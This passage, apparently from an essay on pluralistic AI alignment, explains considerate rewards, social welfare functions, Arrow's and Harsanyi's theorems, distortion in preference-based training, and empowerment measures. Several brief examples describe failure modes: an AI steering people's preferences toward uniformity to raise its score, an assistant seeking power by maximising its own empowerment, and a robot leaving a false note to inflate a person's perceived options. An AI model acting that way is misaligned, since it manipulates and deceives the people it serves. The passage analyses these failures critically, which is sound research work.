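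They illustrate priority with a simulated garden. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and the third agent a coefficient of 1. If its coefficient for the owner is 0, it walks through the garden. At 1, it goes around. At 10, it builds a fence, which takes 50 points from its own score and forces the third agent to take the longer path. The fence saves the owner the 20 points she would lose if the third agent walked through, so building it is worthwhile only if her coefficient is above 2.5, or slightly higher if the third agent's extra steps are counted. If all three had equal weight, the fence would lower their total by more than 30 points.

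A designer could put everyone on the same scale by setting each person's worst possible outcome at 0 and best at 1. This makes the numbers comparable by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. A student who slightly prefers dinner at seven would then count as having as much to gain or lose as one who could end up in hospital.

### Four ways to combine the numbers

Suppose the designer has solved these problems and written down a welfare $v_i$ for each of $n$ people. A social welfare function turns these numbers into one score. Four common choices are

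$$\text{sum} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \qquad\qquad \text{maximin} = \min_i v_i$$

$$\text{generalized Gini} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow} \qquad\qquad \text{Nash} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Maximin scores an outcome by the welfare of the worst-off person. The generalized Gini function sorts the welfare numbers in ascending order, written $v_i^{\uparrow}$, and gives them decreasing weights $w_i$, so worse-off people count for more. It becomes the sum when the weights are equal and maximin when all the weight is on the lowest number. The Nash function multiplies everyone's welfare together and takes a root of the product. The root doesn't affect which outcome scores highest, so the example below leaves it out.

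One evening, the robot has to divide kitchen time among a student who is learning to make dumplings, the tea drinker and the student with the allergy. It has four plans to choose from. The Gini weights are 3, 2 and 1.

| Plan | Allergy | Tea | Dumplings | Sum | Minimum | Gini | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long dumpling session, no cleaning | 1 | 8 | 17 | **26** | 1 | 36 | 136 |
| Medium session, quick clean | 2 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 2 | **38** | 240 |
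| Short session, thorough clean | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 36 | **256** |
| Disinfect all evening | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | **5** | 31 | 150 |

Each function ranks a different plan highest. Under the sum, the dumpling maker's large gain outweighs the loss to the student with the allergy. Maximin raises the lowest number from 4 to 5, even though the other two students lose a total of 5 points. The Gini function and the product rank different compromises highest, and changing the Gini weights would change the Gini function's top plan.

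The scale used for each student's welfare can change which plan has the highest sum. If the designer multiplies the numbers for the student with the allergy by 4, the thorough clean has the highest sum. If the designer multiplies them by 10, disinfecting does. The product still favours the thorough clean in both cases, because every plan's product grows by the same factor. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that this insensitivity to scale is a reason to use the Nash function. But the product depends on where zero is set. If the designer adds 10 to the same student's welfare under every plan, the long dumpling session has the highest product, while the ranking by sum stays the same.

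The choice of zero point matters even more when rewards are negative, as they are in Craft-World. In the experiment with two agents and one key, leaving with the key gave the agents rewards of −24 and −123, and returning it gave them −25 and −33. The products are 2,952 and 825, so an agent that maximised the raw product would leave with the key. The designer has to choose a zero point below every possible result, and that choice affects the trade-offs between the agents.

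A designer can also maximise total welfare subject to a floor for each person. In the example, a floor of 4 rules out the first two plans, and the thorough clean has the higher sum of the remaining two. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their model, adding floors has the same result as maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them. The designer can therefore discuss how badly off someone may become, which is easier than discussing weights. But the floors still need a scale, and if they are too high, no plan will satisfy them all.

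### Where to leave the doll

The considerate reward has its own slot for such a rule. In the kitchen and Craft-World experiments, Alamdari and colleagues used the expected value of the final state $s'$. They also define two other versions of the bonus:

$$F_{\text{worst}} = \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s') \qquad\qquad F_{\text{no harm}} = \sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

The worst-case version uses the possible value function that gives the lowest value. The version that penalises negative change uses the lower of the values of the final state and the initial state $s_0$, so the agent loses reward for making someone's prospects worse but gains none for improving them.

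To compare all three versions, the researchers simulated six agents who want to play with a doll. Each enters separately through its own entrance, loses 1 point per step and leaves the same way. The acting agent goes first and decides where to leave the doll. Its coefficient is 1 for itself and 10 for the bonus, and it considers all six value functions equally likely.

An agent with the expected-value bonus leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. With the worst-case bonus, it minimises the doll's distance from the furthest agent. With the negative-change penalty, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would leave agent 6 worse off. An agent that imagines only its own future tasks leaves the doll at its own entrance, and an agent with no bonus takes the doll with it.

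An example in a corridor shows why the three versions differ. Suppose five people enter at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the doll starts at 10. Leaving aside the acting agent's own steps, the average distance is lowest with the doll at 2, where the five distances total 12. The worst case is best with the doll at 5, where nobody has to walk more than 5 steps but the total is 19. Under the negative-change penalty, the doll stays at 10, where the total is 34. Moving it to 2 would save four people a total of 30 steps and add 8 for the fifth, but the agent gets no reward for the steps saved.

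The negative-change rule therefore protects people from harm but doesn't maximise welfare. It penalises harm rather than banning it, so an agent with a low enough caring coefficient would still harm someone if it gained enough. But no benefit to other people can offset the harm. The rule also treats any initial state as acceptable. If the chopping boards are already contaminated when the robot arrives, it incurs no penalty for leaving them that way, and the student with the allergy stays in her room.

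The worst-case rule takes the minimum over the designer's guesses as well as over people, so a guess with a probability of one in a million can determine what the robot does. The rule can also stop the robot from helping anyone. If one student faces a long job and her value is −20 whatever the robot does, and everyone else's value is higher, the bonus is −20 for every final state. The robot then has no reason to leave milk for the tea drinker. A common remedy is to break ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

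### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

Two theorems from the 1950s limit what a designer can achieve by looking for a neutral rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow assumed that a procedure uses only each person's ranking of the options. Suppose three students vote on dinner. One ranks curry above pasta above dumplings, another pasta above dumplings above curry, and the third dumplings above curry above pasta. Two of the three prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to dumplings, and two prefer dumplings to curry, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

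Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no procedure can turn every combination of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles and also meet three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. Second, no single person's strict preferences may always prevail. Third, the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Amartya Sen showed that the first condition can conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves.

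A designer can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using more information than rankings. The considerate reward does this by adding up numbers meant to measure how much each person gains or loses. Arrow rejected the idea, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Sen later showed that measuring how strong each person's preferences are doesn't remove the impossibility if those measurements can't be compared between people. Avoiding it therefore depends on the comparisons that Alamdari and colleagues find difficult.

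Another way out is to rule out some combinations of preferences. If an odd number of students vote on when to eat, and each likes a time less the further it is from her favourite, majority voting produces no cycles. This would work for dinner times but not for everything a robot does. The designer can also let the ranking of two options depend on other options, as many voting methods do.

Defenders of preference matching justify adding up utilities by citing the theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which starts from preferences between risky prospects. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains how to derive numerical utilities from such preferences. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between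 a strawberry for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has a utility of 0.7.

Their proof compares two coin tosses. In one, Ann and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, one of them gets the fruit and the other gets a coconut, depending on how the coin lands. Each person has the same even chance of getting the fruit either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses. If the group must be indifferent whenever all its members are, the tosses are equally good for the group. If the group's ranking also follows expected utility, and the value of two coconuts is set at zero, the first toss is worth half the value of pleasing both people. The second is worth half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Since the tosses are equally good, the value of pleasing both people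 is the sum of the values of pleasing each one alone.

The theorem establishes that the group's welfare is a weighted sum, but the designer still needs the weights. Ann's weight is how good it is for her to have a banana instead of a coconut while Bob has a coconut, and somebody has to judge this. Mongin (1994) states a version that requires the group to agree with its members only when they are all indifferent. This implies a weighted sum plus a constant, but the weights can be zero or negative.

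Critics also question whether the numbers measure welfare. Ann's 0.7 describes which gambles she would accept, and a cautious person and a bold one might enjoy a strawberry equally but accept different gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Sen found the theorem hardly relevant to utilitarianism for reasons of this kind. They reply that if a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk extends to a ranking of gambles that meets Harsanyi's conditions, his sum is a weighted version of the utilitarian one. This connects the theorem to utilitarianism for people who already accept a utilitarian ranking.

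A designer who prefers maximin or the Nash product has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the robot can give two students 4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Each student expects 5 from the coin, so both prefer it. If the robot multiplies their welfare after the toss, the coin scores 9 and the certain option scores 16, so the robot overrules both students. If it multiplies their expected welfare before the toss, the coin scores 25 and the robot tosses it. But the robot then ranks the toss above either of its possible results, each of which scores 9, and expected utility theory doesn't allow this. Someone who cares about fair chances may still find that ranking reasonable. The designer has to decide whether fairness applies to people's chances or to how things turn out.

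### Voting over policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia try to avoid comparing scales by having people rank policies. In principle, the designer could calculate how good every policy is for each student, rank the policies for each student and hold a vote. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so they treat the possible policies as points in a geometric shape.

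Each point records how often a policy leads to each combination of state and action. Together, the points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A student's rewards divide the polytope into policies she likes less than a given one and policies she likes at least as much. The given policy's rank is the share of the volume she likes less. A rank of 0.8 means she prefers the policy to 80% of the possibilities. Multiplying her rewards by ten doesn't change the rank.

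Familiar voting rules can then be applied to these shares. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest total share. Approval voting counts the people whose share is above some threshold, such as 0.9. Quantile fairness chooses the policy that makes the lowest share as high as possible. The researchers prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least $1/e$, or about 37%. The centre of mass of the polytope is one such policy, though there are often much better ones.

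The rules differ in how hard they are to compute. Finding the fairest policy by quantile takes polynomial time, apart from estimating volumes. Finding the policy that is the most people's favourite is NP-hard, as is approval voting with a threshold above 7/8. The researchers use integer programming for these cases, which is practical for problems of moderate size.

They tested the rules on five simulated warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or in the middle of an incident. An inspector could monitor only one warehouse at a time. In one version, ten people each cared about a random subset of the warehouses, and the researchers randomly scaled these people's penalties. The table shows two measures of the results after rescaling each person's return to run from 0 to 1. A lower Gini index means a more equal result, and a higher Nash score is better.

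| Rule | Gini index | Nash score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Maximin | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The sum gave the highest total but almost ignored one person. Maximin did no better on equality, because it favored whoever had the numerically largest penalties. These results are good evidence that the voting rules work when differences in scale are meaningless, but the experiment assumed this both by drawing the scales at random and by rescaling the results.

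In the kitchen, the scale may matter most. Suppose the student with the allergy places washing the boards at 0.9 and rinsing them at 0.1, and each of the other nine places washing at 0.45 and rinsing at 0.55. The Borda totals are 4.95 for washing and 5.05 for rinsing, so the robot rinses. Her share can never differ by more than 1 between two policies, even if one of them could kill her. Quantile fairness would protect her, since the lowest share is 0.45 with washing and 0.1 with rinsing. But it would give the same protection to someone who ranked a tea towel colour equally low.

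The ranks also depend on which other policies are possible. If the robot gains a new arm that lets it do a hundred things the tea drinker dislikes, her shares for all the old policies go up. The Borda rule avoids Arrow's theorem by allowing this dependence.

### What training on comparisons does to average welfare

Most language models learn from people's choices between two replies. These choices give little direct information about how much each person cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this can reduce average welfare. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the best policy would give people twice as much utility on average as the method does.

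They assume that a person with utilities between 0 and 1 chooses reply $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible replies. At $\beta = 5$, this is about 2.5.

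This is because a strong preference can't make someone choose an option more than 100% of the time. Suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from reply A and 0 from every other reply, while 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. At $\beta = 5$, when A is compared with another reply, the minority chooses A about 99% of the time and the majority chooses the other reply about 62% of the time. A therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons and looks no better than any other reply, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

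Reinforcement learning from human feedback can do worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when training keeps the model close to its original version, as training usually does. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. It achieves the best possible guarantee but can't recover the lost information.

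Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that the standard method instead has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as answering each question by picking a random rater and copying that person's choice. This holds if people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and the model is asked the same kinds of question in use as in training. Copying a random rater resembles the robot that finishes the milk on seven nights in ten because seven students in ten don't mind. The choice of raters affects the result, so whoever recruits them is already setting the welfare weights, whether or not they realize it.

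The researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model replies. Some of these people were worse off than if the model had chosen between replies at random, under the standard method, under a version that gives nobody a reason to lie, and even under the policy with the highest total welfare. Welfare floors removed this harm, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, and most of the drop came from meeting the floors of a small number of people. The estimates describe preferences between replies, so they would miss harms that the raters didn't notice.

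Treating different people differently can reduce the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that matches the best possible guarantee for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap, using only one comparison per person. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 under this algorithm and 1.28 under Nash learning. The worst-off group could therefore have done about 8% better with its own best fixed choice than under the new algorithm, and about 28% better than under Nash learning.

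This works for coffee because two people can have different cups. It helps a chatbot that answers users separately, and it would help the kitchen robot cook different meals. It doesn't help the robot decide whether to disinfect a chopping board that everybody uses, because any guarantee for one group limits what the robot can do for another.

### Welfare over time

A group that must share each decision may still be able to favour different people on different days. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* proposes a way to score how well a sequence of decisions does this. A status function records how well each person has done so far, a filter selects the moments at which to check, and an aggregation function combines everyone's status at those moments into a single score.

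In the paper's example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. The status function counts how many times each friend has eaten at their preferred type of restaurant. The filter selects every tenth dinner as a point at which to check these counts. The aggregation function multiplies all the counts from these checks, treating each friend at each check as a separate person.

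Suppose each friend prefers a different type and they have twenty dinners. If the assistant rotates evenly, everyone has a count of 2 after ten dinners and 4 after twenty, and the score is $2^5 \times 4^5 = 32{,}768$. If it instead favours two of the friends early on, so that the counts are 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 after ten dinners but 4 each after twenty, the score is $12 \times 4^5 = 12{,}288$. Using only the final counts would give both schedules the same score, and so would adding the counts instead of multiplying them.

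The order in which the designer combines the counts also matters. If the designer first adds each friend's two counts and then multiplies the five totals, the even schedule scores 7,776 and the uneven one 7,000. The early neglect now makes much less difference because each friend's later dinners compensate for it directly.

Checking too often can make the measure uninformative. If the filter selected every dinner, four friends would have a count of zero after the first one, and the product would be zero whatever the assistant did next. The designer could start everyone's count at 1 or wait for a full round, as one would when judging a robot that delivers parcels to several people in turn. The assistant also has to remember who has had what, since the friends' current location doesn't show whose turn it is.

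The considerate reward, by comparison, is evaluated once, when the robot finishes. A robot that cooks every night could be considerate each time and still always leave the same student slightly worse off. A running count across nights would reveal this. But if a designer used one status number for both dinners and allergies, a month of good dinners could cancel out a trip to hospital.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* warns that an AI system may have an incentive to make people's preferences less diverse, because similar preferences are easier to satisfy. If the assistant could get all five friends to prefer Italian food from the start, every Italian dinner would count for everyone, and the score would be $10^5 \times 20^5$, nearly ten million times that of the fair rotation. The designer could remove this incentive by counting only the tastes the friends had at the start, but then the assistant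 would keep booking sushi for someone who no longer likes it.

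## Specifying and measuring one person's agency

An assistant that shares out dinners fairly among five friends may still choose every restaurant itself. This would not lower the friends' welfare score, because the score counts the dinners each friend liked, regardless of who picked them. But the definition of pluralistic alignment also requires the acting agent to protect other people's agency, so a designer needs a way to measure how much agency a person has.

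In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a set of capacities that people and systems have to different degrees. These include representing the available actions, having goals, forming expectations about the results of each action, planning, and doing all this without outside control. A robot can interfere with most of these capacities, for example by locking a student's cupboard, leaving her with a false idea of what is inside, or changing what she wants from it. Most formal measures would count only the locked cupboard as a loss of agency.

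### High value without control

Suppose the student who is learning to make dumplings comes down for breakfast. In an open kitchen, she can make dumplings, porridge or tea, or leave everything as it is. Her favourite breakfast is worth 8 to her and the effort of making it subtracts 2, so the kitchen's value to her is 6. In a served kitchen, the robot has locked the stove and cupboards and serves her the same breakfast whatever she does. This takes her no effort, so the value is 8. A robot that uses her value function to measure her agency will therefore prefer the served kitchen, even though she can change nothing there.

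A value function adds up someone's rewards regardless of who brought them about. This did little harm in the experiments by Alamdari and colleagues, because the next cook had to do everything herself, so anything that stopped her from acting also lowered her expected reward. But if something else in the kitchen, such as a robot that serves breakfast, delivers the reward, her expected reward can stay high even as she loses agency.

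The designer could look at Q-values instead. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows her usual policy afterwards. In the served kitchen it is 8 for every action, while in the open kitchen it is 6 for making breakfast and 0 for sitting still. The gap in the open kitchen shows that her choice matters there. But a robot that maximised the gap could mistreat her, because making idleness more unpleasant would also widen it.

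Another remedy is to add a reward for when she cooks the meal herself. If that reward is 3, the open kitchen's value rises to 9 and the robot leaves the kitchen open. The designer has protected her agency by deciding in advance what it is worth to her.

### Counting the tasks someone can start

Alamdari and colleagues also give a reward that uses options in place of value functions. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill or task with three parts: an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, which contains the states where someone can start it, a policy for carrying it out, and a rule for when to stop. The initiation set for making dumplings contains the states in which there is flour, the big pan is clean and the stove works. The acting agent's reward is

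$$r_{\text{option}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\[4pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \displaystyle\sum_{\mathcal{I} \in \mathcal{O}} P(\mathcal{I})\, \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{I}}(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the collection of initiation sets, and $P(\mathcal{I})$ is the probability that someone will attempt the task that $\mathcal{I}$ belongs to. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{I}}(s')$ is 1 if she can start that task in the state the robot leaves and 0 if she can't. When every task is equally likely, the bonus is proportional to the number of tasks still available. The open kitchen gets the full bonus for three tasks, and the served kitchen gets nothing.

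They illustrated this reward with a simulated mail room. The acting agent picks up a key, collects a package and has to leave the key in Room 1, Room 2 or the Common Area. Five others, A to E, may want a package later, and each needs the key. Only C and D can enter Room 1, everyone but E can enter Room 2, and all five can reach the Common Area. The acting agent loses 1 point per step and treats each of the five as equally likely to come next.

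| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | Where the agent leaves the key | Others who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the closest place | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | Common Area, the furthest place | 100% |

The coefficient $\alpha_2$ determines how many extra steps the agent will take to help others. Ignoring discounting, moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 adds $0.4\alpha_2$ to the bonus, which is worth 0.4 steps at a coefficient of 1 and 2 steps at a coefficient of 5. Moving it on to the Common Area adds $0.2\alpha_2$, because this helps only E. At a coefficient of 5, that is worth one step, which isn't enough for the agent to move the key there for E.

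Unlike the value function, the reward doesn't require anyone to estimate how much a package is worth to E. But it gives the same credit for every task that someone can start, however badly the task may go. If there is only enough flour to make two dumplings, the designer has to decide whether that state belongs in the initiation set. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that multiplies each indicator by a value function. This would distinguish two dumplings from twenty, but it would require the student's values again.

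### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that needs neither a list of tasks nor a value function. They wanted a general account of what makes a situation good for an animal or a machine, whatever it is trying to do. One of their starting points was the board game Othello, where players improved their strategy when they noticed the importance of mobility, the number of moves open to them.

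Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. A person "sends" a sequence of $n$ actions, written $A^n$, and "receives" whatever her senses register $n$ steps later, written $S_{t+n}$. Mutual information, $I$, measures in bits how much the result reveals about the actions. Empowerment is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

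Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Suppose the student can reliably bring about any of $k$ distinct results. Knowing her actions then leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty beforehand. This is greatest, at $\log_2 k$ bits, when she is equally likely to choose each result. The open kitchen has four results (dumplings, porridge, tea, or everything left as it was), so her empowerment there is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Two ways of making the same tea count as one result.

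In the served kitchen, every action leads to the same breakfast, so $k = 1$ and her empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$, even if she can still press every button on the dead stove. Unreliable control also lowers empowerment. If she can aim only for tea or porridge and gets the wrong one a tenth of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if she always got what she aimed for.

The table adds a third kitchen, where the robot serves nothing, keeps everything locked, and gives her a panel of five lamps she can turn on and off.

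| Kitchen | Value to her | Tasks she can start | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served | 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 bits |
| Open | 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 bits |
| Lamps | 0 | 0 of 3 | 5 bits |

The five lamps have $2^5 = 32$ settings, or 5 bits. Each kitchen would therefore be the best choice for some robot, but the open kitchen is best by both the options reward and common sense.

### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

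*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses empowerment to train assistants that don't know the person's goal. It gives the example of a person in a hallway where heavy objects block the way. A robot could carry the person to the other end or move the objects so that the person can walk. The paper's reward favours moving the objects, because it adds the person's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to the reward for the robot's other tasks.

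In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four heavy blocks that only a robot could move. A robot that inferred the goal from the person's movements did best when it knew the goal was one of two places. The person then always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from the robot's list, the success rate fell to 55%, partly because the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information. With a robot that maximised empowerment, the person reached the goal in every trial but needed 4.8 steps on average.

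Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags shared the controls. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one trained to raise the player's empowerment, which had learned to keep the craft steady. They also rated their control higher with the second copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The training used a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated runs. When the researchers gave this measure too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions and a landed one can't.

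Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use what they call effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's current action affects future states given how she actually behaves. This is easier to estimate than the best she could do under any behaviour. They also prove a link to reward. If $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment, $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward across her possible goals, and $\beta$ describes how consistently she chooses better actions, then

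$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

when the robot looks far enough ahead. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that it is possible to reach every state eventually and that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states. The second assumption is a poor description of a kitchen, where hardly anyone has a goal that concerns the angle of the teaspoons.

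The method was tested with a simulated human, not real people, in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 when the assistant tried to empower the human, 39 when it inferred the human's reward and 69 when it acted at random. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0, in the same order.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Programmers complain that an assistant starts well but then makes decisions that should have been theirs. The training method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant fills in the routine parts and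 leaves the next real choice to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they preferred this assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. The assistant made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), but programmers accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%). They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The participants solved competition-style problems, which differ a good deal from everyday programming.

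The training uses the unpredictability of the next piece of text as an upper limit on how much a programmer's choice affects the finished program, and never calculates the effect itself. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference, and a line that sends customers' data to another company may be entirely predictable from the lines before it. Ellis and colleagues expect the same approach to work for agents that take a predictable action on someone's behalf. For such agents, I would want the threshold to depend on what the action does as well as how predictable it is.

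### Why the agent's own reach is a poor substitute

Like the future-task bonus in the kitchen experiments, attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) protects the acting agent's own abilities. It penalizes the agent for actions that change how well it could pursue a set of extra reward functions chosen by the designer. Alamdari and colleagues note that randomly selected functions were enough to prevent side effects in some simple problems. A later version did well with a single extra function in a more complicated environment.

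This approach is attractive because the designer needs no model of the student. If the robot breaks the only big pan, its own ability to cook falls along with hers, so it has a reason to be careful. The penalty also discourages the robot from gaining abilities, whereas a reward for empowering other people does not. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to raise its own empowerment would be a general power-seeking agent.

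But, as in the Peanut scenario, this protects the student only when her abilities depend on the same things as the robot's. Suppose the robot can open the cupboards by radio. If it locks them, the student can no longer do any of her three tasks, but the robot isn't penalized because its own abilities haven't changed. If it lends her its whisk, it may be penalized even though she can now do more. The options reward and human empowerment handle both cases correctly because they measure what the student herself can do.

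### Unwanted options and irrelevant control

The number of tasks depends on how someone lists them. If the list separates green, black, mint and camomile tea, saving the kettle protects four tasks, while saving the stove for dumplings protects only one. The probabilities $P(\mathcal{I})$ can correct this if they reflect what the student is likely to attempt, but then they fall when she gives up. The student with the nut allergy has eaten in her room since the spring, so a forecast of her behaviour would put the chance that she tries to cook near zero, and the robot would gain almost nothing by washing the boards. The designer needs the chance that she would cook if the kitchen were safe and she knew it, which nobody can infer from her recent behaviour.

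Empowerment does not depend on a list that could be wrong, but it counts all control equally. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of an animal whose ability to produce a flash of light in the dark raises its empowerment whether or not the flash is useful. Alamdari and colleagues make the same objection to using empowerment for assistance.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can leave her unable to achieve anything she might want. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals and gives her a board of seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so she has $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or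 9 bits of empowerment. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach any one of the goals at any of the three steps. Including the case where she never reaches a goal, there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches. Ruiz-Serra et al. also prove that the gap has no upper limit as the number of switches and steps grows.

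One remedy is to choose which parts of the future count, using what *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes as a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state a person seeks to control. With a sensor that registers food and ignores lamps, the lamp kitchen scores 0 bits and the open kitchen scores 2. But the designer has to know that the student doesn't care about the lighting, so the measure again depends on some knowledge of her goals. Another remedy is to measure directly whether people could reach a range of possible goals, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does.

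Even relevant options can be worth giving up. Myers and colleagues point out that a family has fewer holidays to choose from after having a child, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having a child for that reason. The student also gives up options, on a smaller scale, when she uses the last of the flour. A robot that stopped her to keep those options open would defeat her purpose in wanting the flour.

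### Options the student doesn't know about

*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which is based on the true effects of a person's actions, from subjective empowerment, which is based on the effects that person believes they have. If the robot unlocks the cupboards overnight and tells nobody, the student's objective empowerment rises but her subjective empowerment doesn't, and she may go hungry because she thinks the cupboards are still locked.

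Suppose the student thinks the stove is broken, so she believes she can only make tea with the electric kettle or do nothing. Her objective empowerment in the open kitchen is 2 bits, but her subjective empowerment is 1 bit. A note saying that the stove works would raise her subjective empowerment to 2 bits without changing the kitchen. But a robot that maximised only subjective empowerment could leave the same note on a broken stove. A robot that maximised only objective empowerment wouldn't leave the false note, but it would have no reason to write the true one either. A designer could score the results that she can both achieve and foresee, which requires a model of her beliefs.

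The options reward has the same gap, and it also misses the loss of a skill. An initiation set is a set of states, and in the simulations a state records positions and objects. If the robot cooks every night for a year, the student may forget how to fold a dumpling, but the robot still receives its full bonus because the flour, pan and stove are still there. To reflect the loss, the state would have to record what she knows how to do, and the robot can't observe that by looking around the kitchen.

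### Preserved compared with what?

Measuring a change in someone's abilities requires a baseline, just as measuring a change in welfare does. Suppose the student could start all three tasks at six in the morning. By eight, her housemates have used up the flour, as they would have even without the robot, leaving porridge and tea. The robot also shuts off the stove, which leaves only tea. She can now start two fewer tasks than at six, but only one fewer than she could have without the robot. The second comparison is a fairer measure of the robot's effect.

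The robot could also compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. It would then incur a penalty for shutting off the stove at seven. By five past, doing nothing would leave the stove off, so leaving it off adds no penalty and the robot has no reason to turn it back on.

Each comparison suits a different complaint. The housemates shouldn't be able to blame the robot for the flour, which favours comparing with a morning without it. But after the robot has cooked for a year, nobody may have shopped for a morning without it, and few people may remember how to cook, so almost anything the robot does would look helpful by comparison. For help that lasts a long time, a better comparison is a kitchen that never had the robot, though somebody would have to estimate what the students would be doing there.

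### What she believes

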